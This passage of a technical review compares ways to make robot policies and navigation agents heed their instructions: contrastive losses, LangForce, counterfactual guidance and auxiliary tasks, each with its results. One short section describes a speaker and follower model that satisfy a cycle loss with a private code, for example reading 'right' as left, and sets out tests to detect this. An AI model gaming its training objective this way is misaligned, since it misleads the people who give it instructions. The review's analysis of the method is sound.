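On R4R, DELAN raised the HAMT agent's nDTW from 50.3% to 54.0% and its success from 44.6% to 45.5%. Its main effect there was to improve path following, unlike CITL's. Du and colleagues also tested HAMT's individual skills on Room-Across-Room (RxR), a larger dataset in English, Hindi and Telugu. With DELAN, the score for finding objects rose from 12.0 to 15.6, and the landmark loss alone raised it to 14.7. The score for turning rose less, from 39.6 to 40.7.

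The R2R ablations are harder to interpret. DUET, another agent, succeeded 72.80% of the time in new buildings alone and 73.35% with the full DELAN. Removing only the score that compares the whole instruction with single viewpoints lowered success to 71.56%, which is worse than having no contrastive loss. Differences this small may come from variation between training runs. DELAN had a clearer effect on DUET's SPL, which rose from 61.70% to 63.39%.

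### Pairs from other languages and other buildings

Li, Tan and Bansal (2022), in *CLEAR*, used the nine instructions that RxR provides for each route. Their language loss pulls two instructions for the same route together, often across languages, so that the representation keeps what they have in common. Their visual loss pairs routes in different buildings that have similar instructions, and an object detector keeps only the pairs of views that share an object. After this stage, the agent learns to navigate as usual. These are the results in new buildings:

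| Contrastive training | Success | nDTW |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 51.1% |
| Language | 36.0% | 52.0% |
| Visual | 35.6% | 53.7% |
| Both | 40.4% | 55.4% |

With stronger image features, the two losses together raised success from 41.7% to 44.4%. The visual loss alone narrowed the gap between familiar and new buildings, mostly because success in familiar buildings fell from 38.4% to 34.1%.

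### When the batch contains a second right answer

InfoNCE treats each instruction as a mismatch for every other trajectory in the batch, though it may fit some of them. If two of R2R's three instructions for a route are in the same batch, each becomes a false negative for the other's trajectory. The encoders can then lower the loss by representing differences in wording that are unrelated to the route.

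Robot data repeats instructions even more. Suppose a batch contains two demonstrations of each of ten LIBERO tasks. Both copies of an instruction have the same vector, so neither can get a probability above 1/2, and the loss cannot fall below log 2, or about 0.69. *APT* (2026) notes that every moment of a robot trajectory has the same instruction, so a batch of individual moments can contain many repeats.

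If the duplicates are known, the loss can count them as matches. *RAIL* (2026), which aligns the representations of teacher and student policies, does this for identical observations. CITL's cutoff works without knowing the duplicates, but it may discard the most useful negatives. The near-copy in the worked example had a similarity of 0.7, and CITL would have dropped it as a probable match if its similarity had been 0.76.

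*DAIL* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that receive the same task in many wordings, and drew its negatives at random from all the instructions in the dataset. If those instructions named ten goals equally often, about a tenth of the negatives would be false, because they would name the same goal as the correct instruction. DAIL still succeeded on 81.7% of held-out tasks in BabyAI, a simple grid world, compared with 74.1% for the best of five other methods. It also changes how the agent estimates future reward, so the contrastive loss may not account for the whole gain.

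### When the scene is enough to find the match

A trajectory contains both a scene and the actions taken in it, so the information it shares with the instruction has two parts:

I(instruction; trajectory) = I(instruction; scene) + I(instruction; action | scene)

InfoNCE rewards the encoders for all the information that an instruction and a trajectory share, including information about the scene. If every scene has only one task, the instruction adds no information about the trajectory once the scene is known. An encoder that recognizes the kitchen can then match instructions to trajectories without representing any action. Pretrained models make this easy. *Contrastive Representation Regularization for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Lee et al., 2025) found that a vision-language model's representations of robots doing the same task in different kitchens clustered mainly by layout and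 large objects.

Now suppose a batch contains four trajectories from one scene, each with a different task. An encoder that keeps only the scene gives all four the same vector, so the loss cannot fall below log 4, or about 1.39. Batches should therefore include several instructions for each scene, which is possible only if the dataset has them. In ECT, Chen and colleagues use pairs of examples that share one instruction across two scenes, and these would have to count as matches.

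Even in a well-composed batch, the later images in a trajectory may identify the task by showing the bowl already on the stove, but a policy has no such image when it chooses its first movement.

An experiment with CLEAR suggests how the composition of a batch can create a shortcut. When Li, Tan and Bansal paired only instructions in the same language, the success rate was 32.9%, compared with 35.1% without contrastive training. Because the correct match is always in the same language, the encoder can reject many wrong answers in a batch of three languages by language alone. The representations of English and Hindi instructions for the same route ended up 1.55 apart on average, compared with 0.61 when pairs could come from any of the three languages. The shortcut may not fully explain the lower success rate, because training with pairs limited to two of the three languages also did worse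 than no contrastive training.

### Contrastive losses in robot policies

*A^3-VLA* (2026) takes its positive and negative from the same image. It finds the target object automatically by looking for parts of the image that stay still until the gripper arrives and then change. The loss pulls the instruction's vector toward the average vector of those parts and away from the average of the rest. Removing this loss lowered success on VLABench, a simulated manipulation benchmark, from 64% to 61%. With 250 trials per policy, a difference this small could easily be chance. Removing a separate loss that directs attention from the instruction to the target lowered success to 52%.

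Both parts come from the same image, so recognizing the scene does not directly separate them. But the loss never compares two instructions for the same image, so if the soup is always the target in a certain scene, the encoder can make the soup's vector similar to the vector of any instruction given there.

Kim and colleagues' method pulls together the representations of moments when the robot's arm is in a similar pose, without using language to define the matches. Added to GR00T N1.5, it raised success from 65.7% to 69.7% on RoboCasa and from 95.7% to 96.4% on LIBERO. A contrastive loss can therefore improve a robot's success without teaching it to use its instruction. In LIBERO Goal, where the arm starts in much the same pose whatever the request, the loss could pull together moments that require different actions. Success on Goal still rose slightly, from 97.2% to 98.2%.

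A larger gain came from a language loss that needs no negatives and therefore avoids false negatives. In *Lost in Reconstruction*, Li, Jangir and colleagues (2026) trained a tokenizer to convert robot movements into the discrete tokens that a policy predicts. A frozen language model had to reproduce the instruction from the tokenizer's output, so the tokenizer had to preserve distinctions that the instruction expresses, such as "push" versus "flip". With the policy's training otherwise unchanged, success in SimplerEnv rose from 42.7% to 71.9%, over 96 trials per policy. However, SimplerEnv's four tasks do not test how the policy would respond to a new request in the same scene.

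### Why alignment may not change the action

Methods of this kind usually add the contrastive loss to the action loss:

L = L_action + λ L_contrastive

A network can make both loss terms small without grounding its actions in the instruction. One part of the representation can store the instruction, which satisfies the contrastive loss, while the action network uses only a different part, which identifies the scene.

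Jiang and colleagues found a similar separation in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, the policies that usually went to the original target when asked for another object. They trained linear probes (simple classifiers) on the policies' internal representations of the instruction. The probes identified the requested object almost perfectly, both before and after fine-tuning. In π0.5, the middle layers grouped instructions by object before fine-tuning and by scene afterward. The experiment shows that a policy can represent the request accurately and still act on the scene. It does not test the contrastive losses described here, because the policies were trained without them.

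*From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) trained vision-language models to recognize when they cannot answer a question. A loss on internal features raised accuracy by only 0.66 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning. In a separate comparison, losses that acted on the decision whether to answer and kept the response consistent with it added 13.33 points. The equivalent for a robot is a loss on the policy's actions, such as one that compares them with and without the instruction.

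## Training on the difference the instruction makes to the action

The remedies in this section compare the action a policy predicts from the image alone with the action it predicts from the image and the instruction, and strengthen the difference. Lian and colleagues' LangForce does this during training. Counterfactual Action Guidance (CAG) and Residual Semantic Steering (RSS) do it while the robot is running, although RSS also changes the training. All three target the scene shortcut.

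### From Bayes' rule to a training objective

LangForce starts from the same form of Bayes' rule that Lian and colleagues use to explain the scene shortcut. Dividing both sides by p(a | v), the probability of the action given only the scene, and taking logarithms gives

log [π(a | v, ℓ) / p(a | v)] = log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v)

The left side measures how much more probable the instruction makes the action, and the right side measures how much easier the instruction is to guess once the action is known. When ten equally common tasks share a scene and each requires a different action, the instruction raises the correct action's probability from 1/10 to 1, which gives the 3.32 bits calculated earlier. The average of the log ratio over the demonstrations is the conditional mutual information.

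Lian and colleagues propose maximizing the ratio, which rewards actions that reveal the instruction. This objective can make better use of ambiguous scenes in the data, but the ratio cannot rise above zero in a scene that appears with only one task.

### Two orderings of the same input

LangForce adds 64 learnable tokens, called action queries, to the input of Qwen3-VL-4B. The action network receives only the vectors computed at these tokens. Each token can receive information only from the tokens before it, so the position of the queries determines what information they can hold.

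The image-only branch orders the input as image, queries, instruction, so its queries have no access to the instruction. The instruction branch puts the queries last, after both the image and the instruction. The branches share their weights, and both train the action network to reproduce the recorded action. The total loss is

L = (1 − λ) L_action(image, instruction) + λ L_action(image) − βR

R = log p(ℓ | v, q) − sg[log p(ℓ | v)]

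where q stands for the query vectors in the image-only branch, λ is 0.3 and β is 0.1. Lian and colleagues intend R as an estimate of the log ratio. The stop-gradient, sg, makes training treat a term as a constant. Without it, the model could raise R by getting worse at predicting the instruction from the image. A second stop-gradient lets the image-only action loss change the action network but not the vision-language model, which might otherwise learn to rely on the scene alone. After training, the robot uses only the instruction branch.

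### What the implemented loss measures

R does not estimate the ratio in the derivation, because it replaces the action a with the query vectors q. The model computes q from the image v alone, without using the instruction or the recorded action. Since v determines q, an ideal predictor would give p(ℓ | v, q) and p(ℓ | v) the same value, and R would be zero whether or not the policy used its instruction.

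Because the second term is constant during training, raising R requires predicting the instruction better from the image through the queries. This is easiest when the scene reveals the task, so maximizing R encourages the model to learn the correlation that makes the scene shortcut possible. Comparing how well the two branches predict the recorded action would give an estimate closer to the derivation.

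The code confirms this reading. In *LangForce.py* (Yu and Ye, 2025), the recorded actions enter only the two action losses. The file has the version name LangForceV5, which also appears in the training command that Lian and colleagues published. By default, the code scores only the 16 instruction tokens that are hardest to predict, and it gives less weight to examples whose instructions are hard to predict from the image. The paper describes neither step. The examples given less weight are likely to include the ambiguous scenes, where the instruction matters most.

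Lian and colleagues offer one measurement as evidence that the method preserves uncertainty about the task. On LIBERO Goal, LangForce was worse than the ordinary policy at predicting the instructions from the image, with a loss of 9.5 nats per token against 8.5 (a nat is about 1.44 bits). But ten equally likely instructions carry only 2.3 nats of uncertainty in total. Both models were poor at predicting the text, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether they had recognized the ambiguity.

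### LangForce's results

The method did improve success, whatever the reason. In SimplerEnv, it raised the average from 55.2% to 66.5%. The ablations show where the gain came from:

| Version | Success in SimplerEnv |
|---|---|
| Ordinary policy | 55.2% |
| Ordinary policy, also trained to predict the instruction from the image | 56.9% |
| Action queries only | 57.5% |
| Queries and both action losses, without R | 61.3% |
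| Queries and R, without the image-only action loss | 63.3% |
| Full LangForce | 66.5% |

R added about 5 points to the version with both action losses, although predicting the instruction without queries added less than 2 to the ordinary policy. This may be because predicting the instruction through the queries trains them to hold information about the task, which the action network can then use.

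The ordinary policy's four task scores are all multiples of 1/24, which suggests only 24 trials per task. If so, the 11.3-point gain is a little over two standard errors. The 9-point gain over the query-only version is better evidence, because Lian and colleagues ran both versions themselves. Neither comparison directly tests instruction sensitivity, because each SimplerEnv task has its own objects.

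In RoboCasa, LangForce raised average success from 47.8% to 52.6%. It made no difference on the four tasks that start with an object on a plate, where it and the ordinary policy both scored 58.5%. Removing the instruction had lowered the ordinary policy's success on those tasks by 16.5 points, so the gains should have been largest there if LangForce worked by making better use of the instruction. On LIBERO, where there was little room to improve, the average rose from 96.5% to 98.4%.

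The real-robot trials are more informative because several possible targets shared a scene. Lian and colleagues collected 100 demonstrations for each of four vegetables and tested each request 30 times. LangForce succeeded in 97 of 120 trials and the ordinary policy in 71. In a second experiment, the robot trained on green, blue and yellow blocks and had to put colored blocks in a box. When it had to move one block of a familiar color, LangForce succeeded in 25 of 30 trials and the ordinary policy in 21. When the block was red, a color absent from these demonstrations, LangForce succeeded in 9 trials and the ordinary policy in 2. π0.5 did about as well as LangForce on blocks, with 25 successes on familiar colors and 7 on red. These success rates do not distinguish choosing the wrong object from failing to grasp the right one.

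### Applying the contrast while the robot runs

CAG, which comes from *When Vision Overrides Language*, leaves the trained policy unchanged. At each prediction it computes one sequence of actions with the instruction and one without, then combines them:

a_CAG = a_without + ω (a_with − a_without)

The guidance scale ω multiplies the instruction's effect on the action, and a value of 1 gives the ordinary policy. Suppose that without an instruction the arm would move 4 cm left, toward the soup, the usual target in that scene. When asked for the butter on the right, it still moves 1 cm left, because the instruction shifts the movement only 3 cm to the right. With ω = 1.5 the shift becomes 4.5 cm, so the arm moves 0.5 cm right. With ω = 3 the shift becomes 9 cm, so the arm moves 5 cm right. Too large a scale makes the arm less accurate.

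The simpler version gets a_without by running the same policy with its instruction removed. The other trains a separate vision-only policy on the same recordings. The researchers tested both on LIBERO-CF, which requests new tasks in LIBERO scenes, including some with unfamiliar objects. The table shows how often each policy completed the requested task and how often it completed the scene's original task instead, in percent:

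| Policy | Requested: no CAG | Requested: same policy | Requested: separate policy | Original: no CAG | Original: same policy | Original: separate policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 78.6 | 76.3 | 41.0 |
| π0 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 10.4 | 45.0 | 27.6 | 25.8 |
| π0.5 | 13.2 | 16.8 | 21.7 | 60.9 | 43.5 | 36.2 |

CAG was better at disrupting the old behavior than at producing the new one. When a separate policy provided the contrast, OpenVLA-OFT completed the original task 37.6 percentage points less often but the requested task only 1.7 points more often. π0.5 gained most. The share of trials in which it touched the requested object rose from 30.8% without CAG to 40.5% when the same policy provided the contrast and 46.3% when a separate policy did.

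Image generators use a similar contrast and usually learn the unconditioned prediction by dropping the text from random training examples. This method worked badly on LIBERO-CF's spatial tasks, where a version of π0.5 trained this way touched the requested object in 9.5% of trials even with guidance, compared with 39.3% for the unmodified policy. Training with missing instructions had apparently taught the model to act without relying on them.

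On a real robot, CAG with a separate policy raised π0.5's average success by 17.2 points. Each scene had 20 demonstrations of one task and at most one of each alternative. The gain depended on what the policy had already learned. In a further experiment, the researchers varied the number of demonstrations of four alternative tasks and ran ten trials of each:

| Demonstrations of each alternative | Left cup: π0.5 / with CAG | Right cup: π0.5 / with CAG | Cup on plate: π0.5 / with CAG | Cup in basket: π0.5 / with CAG |
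|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 8 | 0 / 0 |
| 1 | 1 / 3 | 3 / 4 | 2 / 7 | 2 / 6 |
| 2 | 4 / 8 | 2 / 5 | 8 / 9 | 8 / 8 |

With no demonstrations, CAG helped only on the task that π0.5 could already sometimes complete. With even one or two demonstrations, the instruction made a difference to the action that CAG could amplify.

### Steering combined with paraphrases

*Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models* (Zhan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces RSS, which applies the same formula as CAG, but to the scores from which the policy generates its actions rather than to the finished actions. RSS also changes the training by having a vision-language model rewrite each instruction in several ways and teaching the policy to produce the same action for all of them. This makes the policy less sensitive to wording, which is different from making it more sensitive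 to the request.

Zhan and colleagues tested RSS on LIBERO with nine versions of the instructions, including paraphrases, shuffled words, masked words and no words. Average success rose from 75.9% to 87.0% for π0.5 and from 52.4% to 82.2% for π0. In every version, success meant completing the original task, so a policy could do well by recognizing the scene.

The results with an empty instruction make the problem plain. These are the success rates of π0.5 with and without steering, before the addition of paraphrases:

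| LIBERO suite | π0.5 | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 65.0% | 87.0% |
| Object | 51.8% | 99.4% |
| Long | 72.0% | 84.8% |
| Goal | 11.4% | 10.8% |

The policy improved only where the scene identifies the task. If RSS also uses an empty instruction for its unconditioned prediction, as its description suggests, the two predictions in the formula are the same and steering has no effect. In that case, the improvement must come from a difference in training and amounts to a stronger scene shortcut. Steering raised π0.5's success with the command "do something" from 46.9% to 69.1%, although Zhan and colleagues warn that RSS may hesitate when commands are that vague.

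In another experiment, which comes closer to testing grounding, they left two LIBERO Goal tasks out of training, then briefly fine-tuned the policy on a few demonstrations of them. Averaged over three lengths of fine-tuning, π0.5 succeeded 49.7% of the time, compared with 48.0% with steering, 55.7% with paraphrases and 53.0% with both. Steering alone did not help the policy learn new combinations of familiar objects and goals.

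### Costs in training and at run time

LangForce adds computation only during training, while CAG and RSS require a second prediction every time the robot plans its next movements.

| Method | Additional training | Cost at run time |
|---|---|---|
| LangForce | A second branch, which can reuse the processed image | No second prediction |
| CAG, same policy | None | 127 ms per prediction instead of 80 ms, with no extra memory |
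| CAG, separate policy | About 3 hours on eight H100 processors for LIBERO | 133 ms per prediction, and 16.5 GB of memory instead of 8.5 GB |
| RSS | Generating paraphrases and fine-tuning on them for 30,000 steps | A second prediction without the instruction |

Lian and colleagues say LangForce increases training time only marginally. Of the four, only CAG without a separate policy can be added to a finished robot policy without any training.

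### Why the contrast also strengthens memorized responses

Subtracting the prediction made without the instruction leaves the instruction's whole effect, which may depend partly on where the named object is now and partly on where it was in training. In the butter example, suppose the butter was on the right in training but is now on the far left. The instruction's 3 cm shift to the right could combine a 1 cm pull left, toward the visible butter, with a 4 cm pull right, toward its old place. Setting ω to 1.5 multiplies both pulls by 1.5. The arm again goes from moving 1 cm left to moving 0.5 cm right, but now this moves it away from the butter.

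Zhang and colleagues observed this effect when they applied CAG to π0.5 after moving the requested objects. CAG improved reaching for the orange juice but cut successful reaches for the alphabet soup from 21 to 5 out of 50. In most of the soup trials, the gripper closed on the butter, which stood where the soup had been.

LangForce's objective would have the same weakness even if the loss estimated the ratio correctly, because memorized movements can have as high a ratio as grounded ones.

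The Pathway-Separated Guidance of Zhang and colleagues uses two guidance scales so that it can strengthen the effect of the image route and weaken that of the direct route, which a single scale cannot do. It adds five times the first effect and subtracts the second. Either adjustment alone improved reaching for the soup and the butter. Neither helped with the barbecue sauce, whose name drew little attention to the right part of the image, so there was no reliable pull toward the sauce to strengthen.

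## Predicting instructions and progress as extra training tasks

An auxiliary loss trains an agent to predict something besides its next action. The agent might reconstruct the instruction from the path, estimate how much of the route it has completed, or turn an instruction into a path and back. As in contrastive training, the total loss is the action loss plus a weighted auxiliary loss. These tasks encourage the agent to represent the instruction in its internal state, whereas LangForce and CAG try to strengthen the instruction's effect on the action.

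For reconstruction, a standard bound shows how much the state must carry. If a decoder predicts the instruction from the state h with an average loss of L_rec bits, then

I(instruction; h) ≥ H(instruction) − L_rec

If ten instructions are equally common and the reconstruction loss is 0.5 bits, h contains at least 2.82 of the 3.32 bits needed to identify the instruction, but the action may not depend on those bits. Jiang and colleagues could identify the requested object almost perfectly from π0.5's internal state, although the arm usually went to a different object. A reconstruction loss would have corrected little in that case.

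### A speaker trained apart from the agent

In *Speaker-Follower Models for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Fried, Hu and colleagues (2018) trained a speaker network to predict the human-written instruction for a route from the route's images and actions. The speaker is separate from the navigation agent, called the follower, so the speaker's loss does not change the follower.

The speaker helps in two other ways. Before the follower trains on human instructions alone, it also trains on instructions that the speaker generated for 178,000 new routes. At test time, the follower proposes up to 40 routes, and the system picks the route r with the highest value of

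P_speaker(ℓ | r)^0.95 · P_follower(r | ℓ)^0.05

In new buildings, the generated data alone raised success from 19.9% to 24.6%, and ranking routes without that data raised it to 34.5%. Part of the benefit of ranking came from the search. A follower trained on generated data succeeded 30.5% of the time when it searched for routes and ranked them by its own score. Adding the speaker's score raised this to 39.3%, so predicting instructions from routes helped substantially without changing what the follower had learned. But the search examines places the agent has not yet visited, and the average path grew to 1,257 meters when the agent had to walk to them.

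### Estimating how much of the route is complete

The Self-Monitoring agent was an early attempt to train the navigator itself with an auxiliary loss. Ma, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Self-Monitoring Navigation Agent via Auxiliary Progress Estimation*, added a progress monitor that estimates how much closer the agent is to the goal than when it started. The correct value y is 0 at the start and 1 within 3 meters of the goal. If the goal was 10 meters away and is now 4 meters away, y is 0.6. It becomes negative if the agent ends up farther away than it began. With p as the estimate, the loss is

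L = 0.5 L_action + 0.5 Σₜ (yₜ − pₜ)²

The monitor receives the agent's attention weights over the words, the agent's memory and the current images, so training on the monitor's error can teach the agent to move its attention along the instruction as it advances. Ma and colleagues found this pattern in their agent but not in the Speaker-Follower agent. The two agents also had different architectures, so the comparison does not isolate the monitor's effect.

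In ablations that isolate the auxiliary loss, it raised success in new buildings only from 42% to 44% and lowered success in familiar buildings from 65% to 63%. The monitor was more useful at test time. Letting the agent turn back whenever its progress estimate fell raised success in new buildings to 46%. When the agent searched among several routes, success was 57% with the monitor and 49% without it. Adding Speaker-Follower's generated instructions improved each version by about 1 percentage point.

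### Four extra tasks at once

Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Vision-Language Navigation with Self-Supervised Auxiliary Reasoning Tasks*, introduced AuxRN, which adds four losses to Tan and colleagues' agent:

- **Retelling:** predict the words of the instruction from the route's visual features. The loss is the average of −log p(wᵢ) over the words wᵢ.
- **Progress:** predict t/T, the share of steps taken so far, using a cross-entropy loss.
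- **Matching:** detect whether the instruction's vector has been swapped with another from the batch, again using cross-entropy.
- **Angle:** predict the direction of the demonstrator's next turn. The loss is the distance between the predicted and actual direction.

Each loss has a weight of 1, or 0.5 when the agent trains on generated instructions, which contain more errors. These are the results in new buildings:

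| Added to training | Success | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.40% | 42.89% |
| Retelling | 49.34% | 45.24% |
| Progress | 48.57% | 44.74% |
| Matching | 47.98% | 44.10% |
| Angle | 47.94% | 43.77% |
| All four losses | 50.62% | 45.67% |
| Generated instructions only | 50.28% | 46.84% |
| Generated instructions and all four losses | 54.83% | 50.29% |

The four losses raised success by 4.2 points, the generated data by 3.9, and both together by 8.4. The losses helped about as much with the generated data as without it, so they did more than compensate for a shortage of data. The differences between the individual losses are small enough to be due to chance. Even angle prediction, which is close to predicting the action itself, added 1.5 points, so some of the benefit may come from having any extra training signal.

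Zhu and colleagues argue that the share of steps completed is a less noisy label than Ma and colleagues' distance measure. But with the same squared-error loss, the two labels gave nearly equal success rates in new buildings (46.74% for steps and 46.57% for distance), and the step label did worse in familiar ones. Switching the loss to cross-entropy raised the success rate in new buildings to 48.57%.

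### From instruction to path and back

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Cycle-Consistent Learning for Instruction Following and Generation in Vision-Language Navigation*, trained the speaker and follower together. Their method, CCC, uses two losses:

Instruction cycle: −log Σ_r P_follower(r | ℓ) · P_speaker(ℓ | r)

Path cycle: −log Σ_ℓ P_speaker(ℓ | r) · P_follower(r | ℓ)

In the instruction cycle, the follower chooses a route and the speaker predicts the original instruction from it. Suppose the follower takes the right route with probability 0.8 and a wrong one with probability 0.2. If the speaker gives the original instruction a probability of 0.5 for the right route and 0.1 for the wrong one, the overall probability is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42, and the loss is −ln 0.42 ≈ 0.87.

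The sums cover every possible route or instruction, so training approximates them by sampling. In the path cycle, the speaker generates an instruction for a route, and the follower learns to reproduce the route from it. The follower's update is the same as in ordinary training on a generated instruction, but the speaker also learns. It receives a higher reward when its instruction makes the original route more probable. Gradients cannot pass directly through the sampled words, so the speaker is trained by reinforcement learning.

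A third network, the creator, alters the scenes. It is trained to mix in visual features from another building while preserving whatever the instruction and route require. One loss term encourages it to replace as much as possible, and another penalizes scenes that a discriminator scores as inconsistent with the instruction and route. Because the correct route stays the same, the agent learns from these scenes to ignore irrelevant furniture. Unlike ECT, they do not give it practice in changing its action when the scene requires it.

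The ablations used the Speaker-Follower agent in new buildings:

| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| Separate follower and speaker | 29.9% |
| Path cycle | 33.2% |
| Instruction cycle | 28.6% |
| Both cycles | 35.1% |
| Both cycles and 17,000 routes without instructions | 37.7% |
| Altered scenes, without cycle losses | 41.7% |
| Full CCC | 43.5% |

The altered scenes alone added 11.8 points, more than twice as much as the two cycle losses. Once those scenes were in the training data, the cycle losses and extra routes together added only 1.8 points. Instructions generated by a separately trained speaker gave 36.1%, close to the 37.7% that CCC reached with extra routes but no altered scenes. CCC's training also includes reinforcement learning, which the original Speaker-Follower agent did not use, so the gains over 29.9% may not come entirely from the cycles and scenes. The instruction cycle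 is the part of CCC that most directly rewards the follower for taking a path that reveals its instruction, but it did not improve navigation by itself.

### Navigators built on vision-language models

Recent navigators still use these tasks. *Aux-Think* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains an eight-billion-parameter model to choose actions, generate reasoning about each step, and reconstruct the instruction from the route's images. The prompt selects the task, and the three losses have equal weight. On R2R-CE, a version of R2R in which the agent moves in small steps instead of jumping between viewpoints, success in new buildings rose from 35.1% to 41.3% with the reasoning task and to 44.2% when reconstruction was added. Wang and colleagues did not test reconstruction alone. The extra tasks worked best when used only in training; a model that generated its reasoning before each action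 succeeded only 11.4% of the time.

*Progress-Think* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) predicts the completed part of the instruction instead of a percentage. A separate module receives only the images so far and generates text that should match the beginning of the instruction. The method uses no labels for where each step ends, so the loss considers every possible prefix length k. With C_k as the error on the first k words, the loss is

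−τ log Σ_k exp(−C_k / τ)

where τ controls how strongly the best-fitting prefix dominates. A second loss penalizes progress that goes backward. If the module estimates that 12 words are complete and later estimates 9, the penalty is 3. Neither loss requires the estimate to increase, so a module that always predicts a common opening such as "Walk" could do well on both.

The prefix loss raised the success rate from the baseline's 33.0% to 39.4%, the ordering loss raised it to 41.4%, and a final stage of reinforcement learning raised it to 43.8%. In a separate comparison, predicting a percentage gave 33.4% and reconstructing the full instruction gave 37.7%. The gain does not come from an auxiliary loss alone, because the policy also receives the predicted text at test time and the module adds a second model with two billion parameters.

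By contrast, *StageVLN* (2026) removes its progress and heading predictors after training, so they add no computation when the agent runs. For robot arms, *ProgVLA* (2026) reports that progress prediction gave a small but consistent gain, mostly on long tasks and tasks with several objects.

### A robot policy with correct and shuffled descriptions

In *VLAFlow*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether the content of an auxiliary language task matters. They trained a VLA on about 5,000 hours of robot data and had its vision-language model generate a description of the upcoming movement, with a loss weight of 0.1. In a control, they shuffled the descriptions within each batch so that they no longer matched the movements. They then fine-tuned each policy using only the action loss. The fine-tuning data came from standard LIBERO for both LIBERO tests and from the matching robot for each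 SimplerEnv test. The table gives success rates in percent. LIBERO-Plus alters features of LIBERO tasks such as the lighting, camera and wording, and WidowX and RT-1 are two robots in SimplerEnv.

| Descriptions in pretraining | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus | WidowX | RT-1, matched visuals | RT-1, varied visuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5 | 68.8 | 65.9 | 68.2 | 55.5 |
| Correct | 97.2 | 72.3 | 65.6 | 74.6 | 59.2 |
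| Shuffled | 97.0 | 65.8 | 47.1 | 73.2 | 33.3 |

Xia and colleagues conclude from the gap between correct and shuffled descriptions that the match between language and action is important. But comparing both with no descriptions shows that much of the gap is harm from the wrong ones. On WidowX, the model scored 18.5 points higher with correct descriptions than with shuffled ones, but no higher than with none. On RT-1 with matched visuals, shuffled descriptions still gave 5.0 of the 6.4 points gained with correct ones. A fairer control would use text that is uninformative without being wrong, such as the same neutral sentence for every movement.

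They also tested preventing the action loss from changing the vision-language model. Success on LIBERO-Plus fell from 72.3% to 45.8%, so the language loss could not replace training on actions. The best loss weight may also change during training. *Action QFormer* (2026) starts with a high weight on generating an intermediate instruction and gradually shifts it to predicting actions.

### When the decoder can copy the instruction

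A navigation agent receives the instruction as input, so a decoder with access to the encoded instruction can reproduce it without using the path. AuxRN's ablations suggest that this can happen. These are the results in new buildings for different versions of the retelling task:

| Version | Words predicted correctly | Navigation success |
|---|---|---|
| No retelling | – | 46.40% |
| Speaker's score used only as a reward | 18.88% | 46.74% |
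| Decoder receives no true words | 25.04% | 47.42% |
| Decoder shares the agent's encoded instruction | 38.49% | 48.19% |
| Decoder encodes the true words separately | 25.95% | 49.34% |

Sharing the encoded instruction greatly improved word prediction but gave slightly lower navigation success than encoding the words separately. The shared encoder reads the sentence in both directions, so its vector for each word can contain the word the decoder has to predict. Zhu and colleagues attribute the result to overfitting on the retelling task, and copying is a likely reason.

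A tester can expose copying by giving the decoder the original encoded instruction with images from a different route. If the decoder still reproduces the original instruction, it is copying. *Aux-Think* and *Progress-Think* prevent copying by withholding the instruction, but reconstruction then trains the model to describe routes, without directly requiring it to retain a given instruction while choosing actions.

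A decoder that sees only images can recognize the building and guess an instruction paired with it in training. Testers can check for this by having the decoder choose among instructions for different routes through the same rooms.

### When the step count reveals progress

Low progress error is weak evidence of grounding, because a predictor can achieve it by counting moves, without using the images or the instruction. R2R routes contain five to seven viewpoints, so they require four to six moves. Suppose the three lengths are equally common and the predictor treats every route as five moves long. It estimates 40% progress after two moves and 100% after five or more. Its average error on AuxRN's progress label is about 0.07. AuxRN's average error in new buildings was 0.16, though the agent's paths may have been harder to judge than the demonstrated ones.

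Ma and colleagues' label is harder to guess from the number of steps taken because it falls when the agent walks away from the goal. *ProgressVLA* (2026) still uses time-based labels, marking each moment of a robot demonstration by the share of total time elapsed and arguing that the demonstrations advance steadily. *Recurrent Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Estimating Long-Horizon Embodied Task Progress* (2026) argues that some steps in a task take much longer than others, and reports that labels based on completed steps helped policies more than time-based ones.

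The tester can compare the monitor with a counter and then add a detour or a pause. The monitor's estimate should not rise merely because time has passed. To check that the estimate depends on the instruction, the tester can keep the images the same and add a step to the end, such as "then go up the stairs." The estimated share of the instruction completed should fall.

A model that receives its own earlier progress estimates can also continue their trend and ignore the scene. *Predictive Long-Horizon Progress Modeling with Action-Aware Quantification* (2026) addresses this by altering the earlier estimates during training. After this training, altering them at test time shifted the new estimate by an average of 5.48 percentage points, compared with 8.84 before.

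### When the speaker and follower share a private code

A speaker and a follower can complete the path cycle perfectly without using words in their ordinary sense. Suppose the speaker describes every left turn as "right" and the follower turns left in response to "right." The follower always recovers the original route, so the path cycle loss is zero, but the follower turns the wrong way when a person tells it to turn right.

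Training on human instructions discourages such a code, and CCC includes this training for both networks. *FOAM* (Dou and Peng, 2022) also updates the speaker according to how well the follower performs on human-labeled data. Twenty-five students compared the instructions from CCC's speaker with those from two other speakers and preferred CCC's 68.6% of the time, which suggests that its speaker remained understandable. But the students did not carry out the instructions, so their preference does not show that the directions were correct.

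A tester can check whether the speaker and follower have learned a private code by pairing each with outside partners. People and a second follower, trained only on human instructions, try to follow the speaker's instructions, while the original follower tries to follow human instructions. If the original pair succeeds together but each does poorly with outside partners, they have probably learned a private code.

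## Labelling which words belong to which steps

A progress monitor learns how much of a route is complete, but its labels don't identify the words that describe the current step. Ordinary route data pairs a whole instruction with a whole trajectory, so the agent has to infer which words go with which moves. *GuidedNav* (2026) gives the example of an instruction to walk toward a yellow chair, pass a dining table and enter a room. Moving forward may be correct at all three stages, so the action alone doesn't show which phrase or object should have prompted it.

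Take the earlier instruction "Leave the bedroom and turn left. Walk past the sofa. Stop at the stairs" and its route, A-B-C-D-E. The three sub-instructions share four moves in order, and any of them might account for no moves at all. That leaves 15 ways to divide the moves, and a label for the whole trajectory fits all of them. Finer labels settle the matter at three levels:

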